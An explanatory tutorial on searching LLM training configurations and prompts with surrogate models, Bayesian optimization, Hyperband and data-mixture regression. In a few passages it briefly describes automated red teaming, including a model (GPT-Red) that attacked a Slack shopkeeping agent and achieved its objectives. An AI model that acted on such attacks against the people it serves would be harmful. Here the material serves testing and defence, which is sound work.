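# Searching large sets of model configurations and prompts with surrogate models and automated tests

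## What is searched, and what a test can get wrong

People who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, face many choices whose effects they can't calculate in advance. They must decide how strongly each batch of training text should change the model, how much of that text should be computer code, and how to word the standing instructions given to the finished model. The dependable way to compare two options is to try both and measure the results. In automated search, a program tries many options, measures each one using little computation, and uses the measurements to decide what to try next. Safety researchers use the same methods for red teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave.

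A candidate is any item in the set being searched. It can be a prompt (the text a model receives) or a configuration (the choices that define a training run).

### A training run and a shopkeeper

After each batch of training text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts such text a little better. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Too high a rate can make training break down, and too low a rate makes it slow. The data mixture is the share of the text that comes from each source, such as web pages, code, scientific articles and books. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), a poor split at the scale of current training runs wastes computing and produces a weaker model.

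In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) tested its choices of data, architecture and training settings for a model with 80 billion parameters. The team trained four versions from scratch, each on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and changed one group of choices at a time. A new data mixture raised the average score on a set of benchmarks (fixed collections of test questions) from 63.03% to 66.95%. A new architecture then raised it to 68.61%, and a new learning rate and batch size raised it to 69.12%. These gains are small, and each required a training run that few organisations could afford.

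A search over prompts can instead aim to find attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to write attacks on other models. One of its targets was Vendy, an agent that talks with customers in Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. GPT-Red achieved all three objectives in that exercise. Here the candidates are the inputs an attacker could present to the agent, and a success is an input after which the agent does something its owner would not want.

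A model can fail on an ordinary question that nobody wrote as an attack. The Alice AI Team found such a failure with a Russian question meant to ask how long crow eggs take to hatch. Its wording resembled an ambiguous question in the training data, and the model replied with the number of eggs in a clutch. With one worked example before the question, the model gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the hatching time. The candidate in a prompt search is therefore the whole text the model receives, including any examples, and a small change to any part of it can hide or expose a failure.

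### Why nobody tests everything

If a configuration has ten settings and each can take ten values, there are 10^10, or ten billion, possible configurations.

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch to learn how the best learning rate and batch size depend on model size and the amount of data. This took nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 processors, or about 270 hours per model, and most of the models were small by current standards. At that average, training ten billion configurations would take 100,000 processors about 3,000 years. To map just two settings in full for a single model size and amount of data, they trained 120 models.

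Real search spaces are often larger than the ten-by-ten example because many settings vary continuously. *BoLT* (Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test problems for search methods. One problem has seven settings for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The learning rate alone can take any value between one millionth and one thousandth. For prompts, a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10<sup>60</sup> different twenty-word strings, nearly all of them gibberish, so a prompt search usually starts from a pool written by a language model. The pool in *BoLT* holds 5,014 instructions for solving mathematics problems. With the same model and problems, an instruction asking for a concise, technical style gave 81% correct answers, and one forbidding intermediate steps gave 37%.

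Searching a large set of configurations is feasible because similar configurations tend to give similar results. Li and colleagues found that the training error, plotted against learning rate and batch size, forms a bowl with a flat region around its lowest point. A search can therefore infer something about an untried configuration from its neighbours, and it can stop near the best one without adding much error. Relying on this similarity is less safe with prompts.

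### The search as a loop

A search begins with a pool of candidates and a screen, an automated test that uses few enough resources to run on many of them. The program fits a surrogate model to the first results. This statistical model predicts the results for untested candidates. An acquisition function uses these predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next candidate. The program tests that candidate, adds the result to the surrogate's data and chooses again. When the budget runs out, the program sends the few best candidates to a confirmation test, which is slower and uses more resources.

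Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, ran such a loop over data mixtures and model settings together. In their example, a budget of 50,000 training steps allows 50 full runs of 1,000 steps each. To test more configurations, they use proxy runs, which are shorter or smaller runs that stand in for full ones. They first complete some full runs and use these to train a neural network that predicts the score at step 1,000 from the configuration and the scores in the first 100 steps. Each new candidate then needs only 100 steps. If they start with 20 full runs, these take 20,000 steps, and the remaining 30,000 are enough for 300 short runs. The search then covers 320 runs instead of 50, but 300 of the results are predictions. More full runs at the start improve the predictions but leave room for fewer candidates,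 so the split of the budget also needs to be optimised.

A smaller model can serve the same purpose as a shorter run. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) predicted good settings for an 8-billion-parameter model from runs with 100 million and 500 million parameters, using 92% less computing than a search with nine full-size runs.

A search over prompts uses the same loop with different parts. *CART* (2026), which treats red teaming as a search under a limited testing budget, divides the work among a challenger that writes an input, a target that responds to it, and a judge, which is a program or language model that checks whether the response shows the behaviour being sought. Testing a prompt costs far less than training a model, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProEval* that one output can take seconds, that reliable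 judgement often needs paid human raters or an expensive model, and that a full evaluation of several models can cost thousands of dollars. Their surrogate estimates how badly a model will do on an untested input, partly from the input's resemblance to known failures, and the program tests inputs where failure looks likely or the estimate is most uncertain. They report that models fail on inputs tested this way two to five times as often as on inputs from other methods that use a language model to generate them.

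Confirming a surrogate's prediction is worthwhile even when time is short, because it can reveal problems that did not appear in smaller models. The Alice AI Team predicted a learning rate from small models and tried it in a preliminary run of the large one. The training error rose sharply, although the smaller models had been stable, and the team had to stabilise training before it could use the rate. According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), surrogates for data mixtures are not guaranteed to transfer beyond the models and data on which researchers fitted them.

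### Noise and mismatch

A test can mislead in two ways. Write $f(x)$ for the property of candidate $x$ that matters, such as how useful the finished model will be. Write $g(x)$ for what the test measures on average. A single test result is then

$$y = g(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that differs from one test to the next. It comes from the random numbers with which training starts, from the order of the data, and from the element of chance in a model's answers.

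Repeating a test reduces noise. If the repeats are independent, the average of $n$ of them has a typical error $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single test, so four repeats halve the error. This is why the experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) used three random starts, or seeds, for every pair of learning rate and batch size. The right number of repeats can depend on the candidate. When Chew and colleagues tested each of 100 data mixtures five times on a mathematics benchmark, the scores varied most for mixtures that began with a lot of mathematics data and little instruction-following data.

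The average of many repeats approaches $g(x)$, but the search is meant to rank candidates by $f(x)$. The gap between the two is called mismatch, and more repeats do not shrink it. A gap that is the same for every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, but if it differs between candidates, the test can rank worse candidates above better ones.

The Alice AI Team ran into this problem when choosing a learning rate and batch size. Following common practice, it judged its small runs by their loss (how badly a model predicts text) on documents held back from the training data. It then checked the prediction with runs of 2 trillion tokens. A batch half the recommended size, with the learning rate recalculated to match, did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48. At the team's 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about three differences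 among 59 benchmarks, so noise is a poor explanation for ten in the same direction. This calculation is rough because the benchmarks overlap in what they measure.

The team next ranked a set of models twice, by loss and by average benchmark score. The rankings agreed 42% of the time. When the team measured loss on a selected set of code, agreement was 94%, and on selected web documents it was 87%. These higher figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team had picked the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. Changing the loss measure raised the recommended learning rate by about 60%. More repeats of the original small runs would have made the measurements more precise, but they would still have measured the wrong quantity.

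A mismatch can also come from a detail of the test. Chew and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens to reduce the cost of testing 5,014 prompts, and the winning prompt asked for concise solutions. They note that another prompt might have won under a different limit.

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same candidate agree. Predictive validity is the correlation, across candidates, between the score on a screen and the property that matters. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply both terms to drug discovery, where companies screen huge libraries of compounds for the few that will succeed as medicines. The comparison is useful because the industry has decades of records on both its cheap tests and the clinical trials that later showed which compounds worked.

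On a fixed budget, running more repeats leaves less money for a broader test. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between repeating each benchmark and adding more benchmarks. Someone who wants to know whether a result holds elsewhere may do better to add benchmarks, even if that means fewer repeats.

### When good candidates are rare

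Many screens give each candidate a pass or a fail. For example, a test of 10,000 candidates, 100 of them good, might pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad candidates | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All candidates | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates that are good, here 1%. The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, 90%. The false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass, 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of passing candidates that are good, here 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. Someone who hears that the test is "90% accurate" will probably expect a much higher value. It is low because bad candidates outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, so even though only a tenth of the bad ones pass, that is 990 candidates, compared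 with 90 good ones.

The calculation is shorter in odds. Scannell and Bosley multiply the ratio of good to bad candidates before a test by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here the test multiplies a ratio of 1 to 99 by nine, giving 1 to 11. A lower false positive rate therefore helps far more than a higher true positive rate. A test that caught all 100 good candidates but still passed 10% of the bad ones would have a positive predictive value of 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1%, with the true positive rate still at 90%, would raise it to 48%.

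Repeating the same test helps if bad candidates passed because of noise, but not if they passed because of mismatch. If all the errors were noise, independent each time, 81 of the 90 good candidates and 99 of the 990 bad ones would pass again, and the positive predictive value would rise to 45%. If all the errors came from mismatch, the same 1,080 candidates would pass again and the value would stay at 8%. Most real tests probably have both kinds of error. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as its judge, and lists possible false positives and false negatives from it as limitations. If such a judge mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, it is likely to do so again. To remove those answers, the researcher needs a test that makes different mistakes.

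## How a surrogate model chooses the next candidate

Bayesian optimization is a way to run the search loop described above when each test is slow or expensive. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to the 1960s and describes its typical use, in which each test takes minutes or hours and only a few hundred can be run.

The program first tests a few candidates, often random ones, spread over the whole space, and fits the surrogate to their results. It then computes the acquisition function for many other candidates, which is quick because it needs no new tests. It tests the candidate with the highest value, refits the surrogate and repeats. At the end it returns either the candidate with the best score or the one with the best predicted score. If the tests are noisy, these can differ.

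### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It starts from an assumption about all candidates before any test: their results follow a normal distribution, and similar candidates have correlated results. A function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, fixes how fast the correlation falls as two candidates move apart. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

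where $\ell$ is a length. With $\ell = 1$, two candidates one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and two candidates three units apart have a correlation of 0.01.

Suppose the program has tested $n$ candidates and collected their scores in a list $\mathbf{y}$. If the prior mean (the prediction before any test) is zero, the predicted mean and variance for a candidate $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x .$$

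Here $\mathbf{k}_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each tested candidate, $K$ is the matrix of covariances among the tested candidates, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one test, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\mu$ and $s^2$ are called the posterior mean and variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the scores so far. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the tests, and for a fixed kernel it depends on which candidates were tested, not on their scores.

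The term $\sigma^2 I$ adds the noise variance to the diagonal of the matrix, because the noise in each test is independent. This pulls predictions towards the prior mean, so an unusual score changes them less than it would if the tests had no noise.

A surrogate fitted this way learns $g(x)$, the quantity that the test measures on average. Its uncertainty accounts for noise and missing data, but not for the difference between $g(x)$ and $f(x)$, the property that matters. The surrogate can therefore report low uncertainty even when $g(x)$ is far from $f(x)$.

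### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Let $b$ be the value to beat. If $g(x)$ turns out higher than $b$, the improvement is the difference, and otherwise it is zero. The average improvement under the surrogate's predictions has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x)-b)\,\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-b}{s(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. The value rises with the predicted mean, which favours candidates near good ones (exploitation), and with the standard deviation, which favours unfamiliar regions (exploration).

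As Frazier explains, the rule is optimal when only one test remains. With more tests left, it may be worth testing a less promising candidate to learn about others, but working out the best sequence of tests is usually impractical.

Some programs use a simpler rule, the upper confidence bound $\mu(x) + \kappa\, s(x)$, in which the user sets the weight $\kappa$ on uncertainty. *MixAtlas* (Wen, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose mixtures of training data.

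### One score, worked through

In an example with a single setting $x$, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the kernel has length scale 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. One test at $x = 0$ gives a score of 1.0. With only one test, the matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$ is the number $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The posterior mean at $x = 0$ is therefore $1.0/1.25 = 0.8$, a fifth below the observed score because the model allows for noise. The posterior variance there is $1 - 1/1.25 = 0.2$.

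| | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Expected improvement over 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Expected improvement over 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Expected improvement over 1.0, noise wrongly set to zero | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When the value to beat is 0.8, $x = 1$ has the highest expected improvement of the three points. Its predicted mean is much lower than that of $x = 0$, but its score is far less certain. The score at $x = 3$ is even less certain, but there is almost no reason to expect a good result there. Over all values of $x$, expected improvement peaks at about 0.21, at 0.75 units on either side of the tested point.

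Suppose the program now tests $x = 1$, gets 0.4, and refits the surrogate. The posterior mean at $x = 0$ is still 0.79, and this is the new value to beat. Expected improvement falls from 0.20 to 0.05 at $x = 1$ but stays at 0.20 at $x = -1$, so the search moves to negative $x$.

With the upper confidence bound, the first choice would have depended on the weight $\kappa$. Of the three points, $x = 0$ has the highest bound when $\kappa = 0.5$, $x = 1$ when $\kappa = 1$, and $x = 3$ when $\kappa = 4$.

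The last row of the table leaves out the noise. The posterior mean at $x = 0$ becomes 1.0 with no uncertainty, and expected improvement there is zero, so the program will never test that candidate again. If the score was high by chance, it stays uncorrected, and every later candidate has to beat an inflated score.

The errors are worse when two tests lie close together. For example, $x = 0$ might score 1.0 and $x = 0.1$ might score 0.4, a difference well within the noise. A surrogate that assumes no noise must pass through both points exactly, so it has a steep slope between them. Extending that slope to $x = -1$ gives a prediction of about 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.55. With the correct noise variance, the prediction there is 0.43. The first surrogate would therefore direct the search toward a false peak created by fitting the noise.

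### Versions for noisy tests

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) notes that expected improvement was developed for problems without noise. One difficulty with noisy scores is choosing the value a new candidate has to beat. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three options: the best score seen so far, the best posterior mean among tested candidates, and the best posterior mean anywhere in the space. Using the best score is risky because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high by luck.

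A search's regret is the total shortfall of all its tests from the best possible result. With either posterior mean as the value to beat, the average regret per test has been proven to tend to zero. With the best score as the value to beat, it has been proven only that either the same kind of guarantee holds or the shortfall of the best result falls quickly.

The proofs offer limited practical assurance. They assume that the true function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process the program uses, with noise of constant variance. For the squared-exponential kernel and the best posterior mean anywhere, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ tests. Halving the bound therefore takes at least sixteen times as many tests, and a logarithmic factor that grows with the number of settings raises that number further. Real searches can do much better than this upper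 bound, but the proofs don't guarantee that they will.

The other difficulty is that expected improvement assumes the next test will reveal $g(x)$ exactly. The knowledge gradient, another acquisition function in Frazier's tutorial, drops this assumption. It measures the expected rise in the best posterior mean after one more noisy score.

The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose the program must recommend a candidate it has tested. Expected improvement gives a repeat at $x = 0$ a value of 0.18, nearly as much as a new test at $x = 1$. But with only one tested candidate, the program will recommend $x = 0$ whatever the repeat shows, so the repeat is worth nothing yet. Under the same restriction, the knowledge gradient is 0 at $x = 0$, 0.11 at $x = 1$ and 0.09 at $x = 3$. Repeats become valuable later, when two or more candidates are close and another score could change which one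 the program recommends. Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient improves on expected improvement slightly on noise-free problems and substantially on noisy ones, but needs more computation for each choice.

### Random forests, density estimators and neural networks

A Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per test, so doubling the number of tests multiplies the work by about eight. It also needs a measure of distance between candidates. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) lists these problems and sensitivity to the kernel's built-in assumptions as reasons to prefer other surrogates for large searches.

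A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the tested candidates into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the learning rate exceeds 0.01, and predicts that a new candidate will get the average score of its group. The trees differ because each is built from a random part of the data. The forest averages the trees' predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Forests suit spaces with many discrete choices because the questions can also be about those choices, such as which attention pattern a model uses. The program SMAC combines a forest with expected improvement.

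The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) chooses candidates without predicting their scores. It splits past tests into a good group and the rest, estimates each group's density across the space, and picks the candidate with the highest ratio of the first density to the second. Suppose 6 of the 10 best configurations use a certain attention pattern, as do 10 of the other 40. The ratio for that pattern is 0.6/0.25, or 2.4, so TPE favours it. According to Falkner and colleagues, maximising this ratio is equivalent to maximising expected improvement, and fitting time grows linearly with the number of tests. TPE therefore suits searches with hundreds or thousands of quick tests over settings of mixed types. The original version estimates a separate density for each setting and can miss settings that work only in combination, so Falkner and colleagues replaced these with one density over all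 settings.

Neural networks can also act as surrogates. One network gives a prediction without an uncertainty, so the program trains several networks, or draws many plausible sets of weights for one, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their predictions. Neural networks are most suitable when there is a lot of past data, for instance from earlier searches on related problems.

Klein, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Surrogate Benchmarking for Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared these methods on three kinds of problem, with two, six and eight settings. They used a neural network fitted to real results to generate 1,000 artificial tasks of each kind, and ran each method 20 times per task. The Gaussian process did best overall, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of settings grew. Noise hurt both it and the forest. A neural surrogate came second and seemed to suffer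 less from noise. Generating the tasks with a neural network may favour neural surrogates, and the researchers tried to limit this effect by using a different network design in the search. The Gaussian process and the neural surrogate were so slow that they got 100 tests per task, while the other methods got 200.

The same work shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. On a set of 1,000 simple test functions, the neural surrogate was significantly worse than all the other methods. But when Klein and colleagues picked nine of those functions at random and repeated the runs many times, the neural surrogate was significantly better than all but the Gaussian process. The extra runs made the result precise for those nine functions, but not for the full set.

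### Where surrogates break

Frazier puts the limit for most successful applications at about 20 settings. This is because the correlation between candidates shrinks quickly as they differ in more settings. Under the squared-exponential kernel, two candidates that differ by one length scale in a single setting have a correlation of 0.61. If they differ by that much in each of ten settings, the correlation is 0.007, and in each of twenty it is 0.00005. A test then gives almost no information about candidates that differ this much in every setting, so the surrogate's predictions stay close to the prior nearly everywhere.

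This limit is disputed. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) cites a paper titled *Vanilla Bayesian optimization performs great in high dimensions*. One way around the problem is to assume a smoother function. With twenty settings, a kernel length of $\sqrt{20}$ brings the correlation in the last case back to 0.61. Another is to give each setting its own kernel length, so the surrogate can learn to ignore settings with little effect. Both approaches depend on the true function being as simple as the kernel assumes.

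Discrete options, such as optimisers or attention patterns, have no natural distance between them, so a Gaussian process needs a special kernel to compare them. Some settings also exist only when another has a certain value. For example, a network with three layers has no fourth-layer width to set. For text, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fits the Gaussian process to those numbers. The surrogate can then be no better than the embedding. If two prompts have similar embeddings but opposite effects on the model, the surrogate will average their effects.

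**Unequal noise.** The term $\sigma^2 I$ assumes the same noise variance for every candidate, and Frazier says that almost all work on Bayesian optimization does the same. Chew and colleagues found that some data mixtures give much noisier scores than others. In the worked example, a score of 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.25 gave a posterior mean of 0.8. If the true noise variance were 1, the mean should be 0.5, and a surrogate using 0.25 would overrate the candidate. Over a long search, this draws the program towards noisy regions, where lucky scores are most common. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) corrects the formula by giving each observation its own variance, but estimating those variances with repeated evaluations uses up the budget.

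**Overconfidence far from the data.** At $x = 3$ in the worked example, the Gaussian process returned to its prior, with a standard deviation of 1.00. This high uncertainty depends on the kernel length. With a length of 3, the prediction at $x = 3$ would have been 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.84, the same as a length of 1 gives at $x = 1$. A single bad score would then make a large untested region look poor. Programs usually estimate the length from the data, and with few tests the estimate can be badly wrong. As remedies, Frazier describes using a prior distribution that discourages implausible lengths and averaging over many possible lengths instead of using one estimate.

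Forests have a different weakness. Their trees may agree closely about a region where nobody has tested anything, because each tree predicts the same value, the average of its last group, for every candidate beyond the outermost tested one. Several neural networks trained on the same results can also make the same wrong guess. Falkner and colleagues guard against a misleading surrogate by choosing a fixed share of candidates at random, which also limits how much slower than plain random search their method can be.

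### Random search as the yardstick

Random search draws candidates at random, tests them and keeps the best, without using a surrogate. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws falls in the top 5% of all candidates is $1 - 0.95^n$, which reaches 95% at about 60 draws, regardless of how many settings there are. If only one candidate in 10,000 has the desired property, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 30,000 draws. Random search is therefore hard to beat when good candidates are common, but impractical when they are rare and each test takes a lot of time or compute.

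Before 2012, researchers mostly tuned neural networks by hand or tested every combination on a grid. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed that random search finds models at least as good as those from grid search in a small fraction of the time. They explained that most settings matter little. If only one of two settings matters, a 10-by-10 grid tries ten values of it, while 100 random draws try 100.

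In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) found random search unreliable for training deep belief networks, an older type of neural network. They got better results with sequential methods based on expected improvement. When Klein and colleagues later tuned XGBoost, a prediction method, on ten real datasets, a Gaussian process beat random search on seven, tied on two and lost on one.

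A fair comparison also has to account for how easily random search runs on many machines at once. Eimer and colleagues suggest giving random search two, four or ten times the budget of the method under study. If a surrogate search can't beat a random search that runs four times as many tests, someone with four times the processors may prefer the simpler random search.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) directly compares search methods on language-model training. The task comes from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tries to improve a model of about 50 million parameters through five-minute training runs. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode a byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one processor to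 tune 14 settings, and the researchers repeated each search three times.

The starting configuration scored about 0.991, where lower is better. Random search reached 0.9873 on average, SMAC 0.9778 and TPE 0.9768, so TPE's improvement was nearly four times as large as that of random search. CMA-ES, which keeps a normal distribution over the settings and shifts it towards good results, reached 0.9785. The comparison did not include a Gaussian process.

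Many configurations ran out of memory and crashed within 30 seconds, including 56% of the random candidates and 11% of TPE's. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes mattered more than variety. But because crashes were quick, random search completed 568 tests to TPE's 317, which left about 250 successful runs for random search and 280 for TPE. Since these totals are close, avoiding crashes seems to explain only part of the gap between the two methods, and TPE must also have chosen better configurations among those that ran.

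### Language models that propose candidates

A surrogate model starts with almost no information about the subject, but a language model is trained on text about learning rates and memory limits. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to use that information in a search.

One approach is to use a language model in place of the surrogate. Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of such a system, LLAMBO, with the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B. The first scored 0.9862 and the second 0.9882, with random search between them. In the first version, 48% of runs crashed, although the model could see which earlier runs had failed. In the second, 61% crashed, but that version hid failed runs from the model, so its crash rate is poor evidence about what language models can learn.

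Another method is to show the model all past results and ask it directly for the next configuration. This scored 0.9904, barely better than the starting point. The model stayed in a narrow region, and its average step from one candidate to the next was about a seventh of TPE's.

Language models did better when they could rewrite the training code itself. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.9814 this way, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when the study appeared in March 2026, reached 0.9770. Opus effectively tied with TPE, since their results differed by 0.0002 and the three repeats varied by about ten times as much. Ferreira and colleagues nonetheless say that Opus falls short of TPE.

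The best results came from a combination called Centaur. CMA-ES proposes every candidate. On 30% of turns, a language model receives the proposal, the current state of CMA-ES and recent results, and may change the proposal. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and the language model changed it to 64, a power of two that fits the hardware better. It also replaced the attention pattern with one that uses less memory. Centaur scored 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6.

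The language model's share of turns seems to matter more than its capability, at least on this one small task, although Ferreira and colleagues credit the second figure to the stronger model. When they varied that share, a model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 with 10% of turns, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.9746 with half the turns. These figures rest on two repeats each, but they put the small models about level with Opus 4.6. With 80% of turns, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. The comparison leaves out the time the language models took to answer.

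*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) uses a language model to generate proposals and finds that CMA-ES does slightly better on average at tuning XGBoost, because it can find unusual configurations that the language model would not suggest. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports that a loop driven only by a language model stopped improving at 0.977 bits per byte after about 255 runs of autoresearch, while a system with its own model-based search continued improving to 0.934. This result comes from a single example run of the developers' own method, and both versions could change the program itself.

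The largest advantage of language models may be that they can change the program. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours on eight processors to improve existing machine-learning methods for scientific problems. In a second condition with the same budget, the agent could only run random search or TPE over the existing settings. The restricted agent did much worse on every benchmark. On PFDelta, it gained 4.6, compared with 64.4 for the unrestricted agent, which had rewritten the training loss.

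Part of this gap arises because the original developers had already tuned ten of the twenty methods, seven of them, including PFDelta, through an explicit search. Another search over the same settings could improve them only slightly. The surrogate can only rank candidates inside the space someone has defined, and on PFDelta the better method was outside that space.

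## Screening training configurations with short runs and small models

Even with a good search method, testing each candidate configuration requires training a model. Proxy runs reduce the compute this takes, either by stopping training early or by using a smaller model. A configuration that does well in a proxy run may not do well in a full run.

### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. Most versions keep the best third rather than the best half. Suppose a full run takes 81 units of training and the search starts with 81 configurations.

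| Round | Configurations | Training for each | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

Each round uses as much compute as one full run, so the procedure uses as much as five full runs instead of 81. If each surviving run continues from where it stopped, the total falls from 405 units to 297.

The method works if the configurations that lead after one unit of training also lead after 81. But learning curves, which plot the loss against the amount of training, can cross. For example, they cross if configuration A has a loss of $3.0 + 1.0/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ units and configuration B has a loss of $2.8 + 1.5/\sqrt{t}$.

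| Units of training | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.33 | 3.19 | 3.11 |
| Loss of B | 4.30 | 3.67 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.97 |

B starts slowly, overtakes A after about six units and ends well ahead. If 27 or more of the 81 configurations behave like A, successive halving drops B in the first round. A low learning rate can produce a curve like B's, because the model improves slowly at first but may settle closer to a minimum. Repeating the first round would still drop B, because the error comes from mismatch rather than noise.

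### Hyperband and BOHB

Hyperband (2017) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, each with a different starting length. With the same full run of 81 units, it uses five groups of configurations.

| Configurations at the start | Training in the first round | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 34 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 81 | 5 |

This method tries 143 configurations with the compute of about 23 full runs, and ten of them run to the end. It protects slow starters only to a limited extent. B is still behind A after three units, so it is safe from being dropped early only if it falls in one of the last three groups, which together hold 28 of the 143 configurations.

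Hyperband draws its configurations at random and doesn't use the results from one group to choose the next. According to Falkner and colleagues, it easily beats both random search and Bayesian optimization with full-length runs when the budget is small or medium, but its lead over random search usually shrinks as the budget grows. Their method, BOHB, keeps Hyperband's schedule but chooses most configurations with a density model similar to TPE.

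BOHB keeps the results for each training length separate and fits its model to the longest length that has enough results, which means at least three more than the number of settings. A search over 14 settings therefore needs 17 results. After one pass through the table above, 19 configurations have trained for 27 units and only ten for 81, so BOHB uses the results at 27 units. A second pass brings the number of full-length results to 20, and BOHB switches to those. Misleading short runs can distort the model's proposals until this switch. Even after it, they can still eliminate a proposed configuration that improves slowly at first.

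Even if the short runs are completely misleading, Hyperband with five groups is at most five times slower than random search with full runs, and BOHB is at most fifteen times slower if it draws a third of its configurations at random. Falkner and colleagues saw no such slowdown. BOHB often found good configurations more than ten times faster than Bayesian optimization, and it reached the best ones far sooner than Hyperband. Their experiments date from 2018 and covered support vector machines, small neural networks and reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about how often learning curves cross in large language models.

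Chen, Leong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a score at step 1,000 from the first 100 steps. Such a network can in principle recognise a slow starter's curve, like B's, if the full runs used to train it include some slow starters.

### RegMix

The other way to save computing is to use small models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this to data mixtures in *RegMix*. They assume that if one mixture beats another with a small model and a short run, it will also beat it with a large model and a long run. They call this rank invariance.

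They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes patents, emails, computer code and web pages. Some mixtures were nearly even, and others were dominated by a few sources. For each mixture, they trained a model with one million parameters on one billion tokens and measured its loss on web pages. They fitted a regression that predicts this loss from each source's share of the mixture. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. To make the choice less sensitive to errors in the regression, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained the large model on the average.

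Together, the 512 small runs used about 2% of the computing needed to train a single 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues compared a linear regression with LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They tested the regressions on unseen mixtures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

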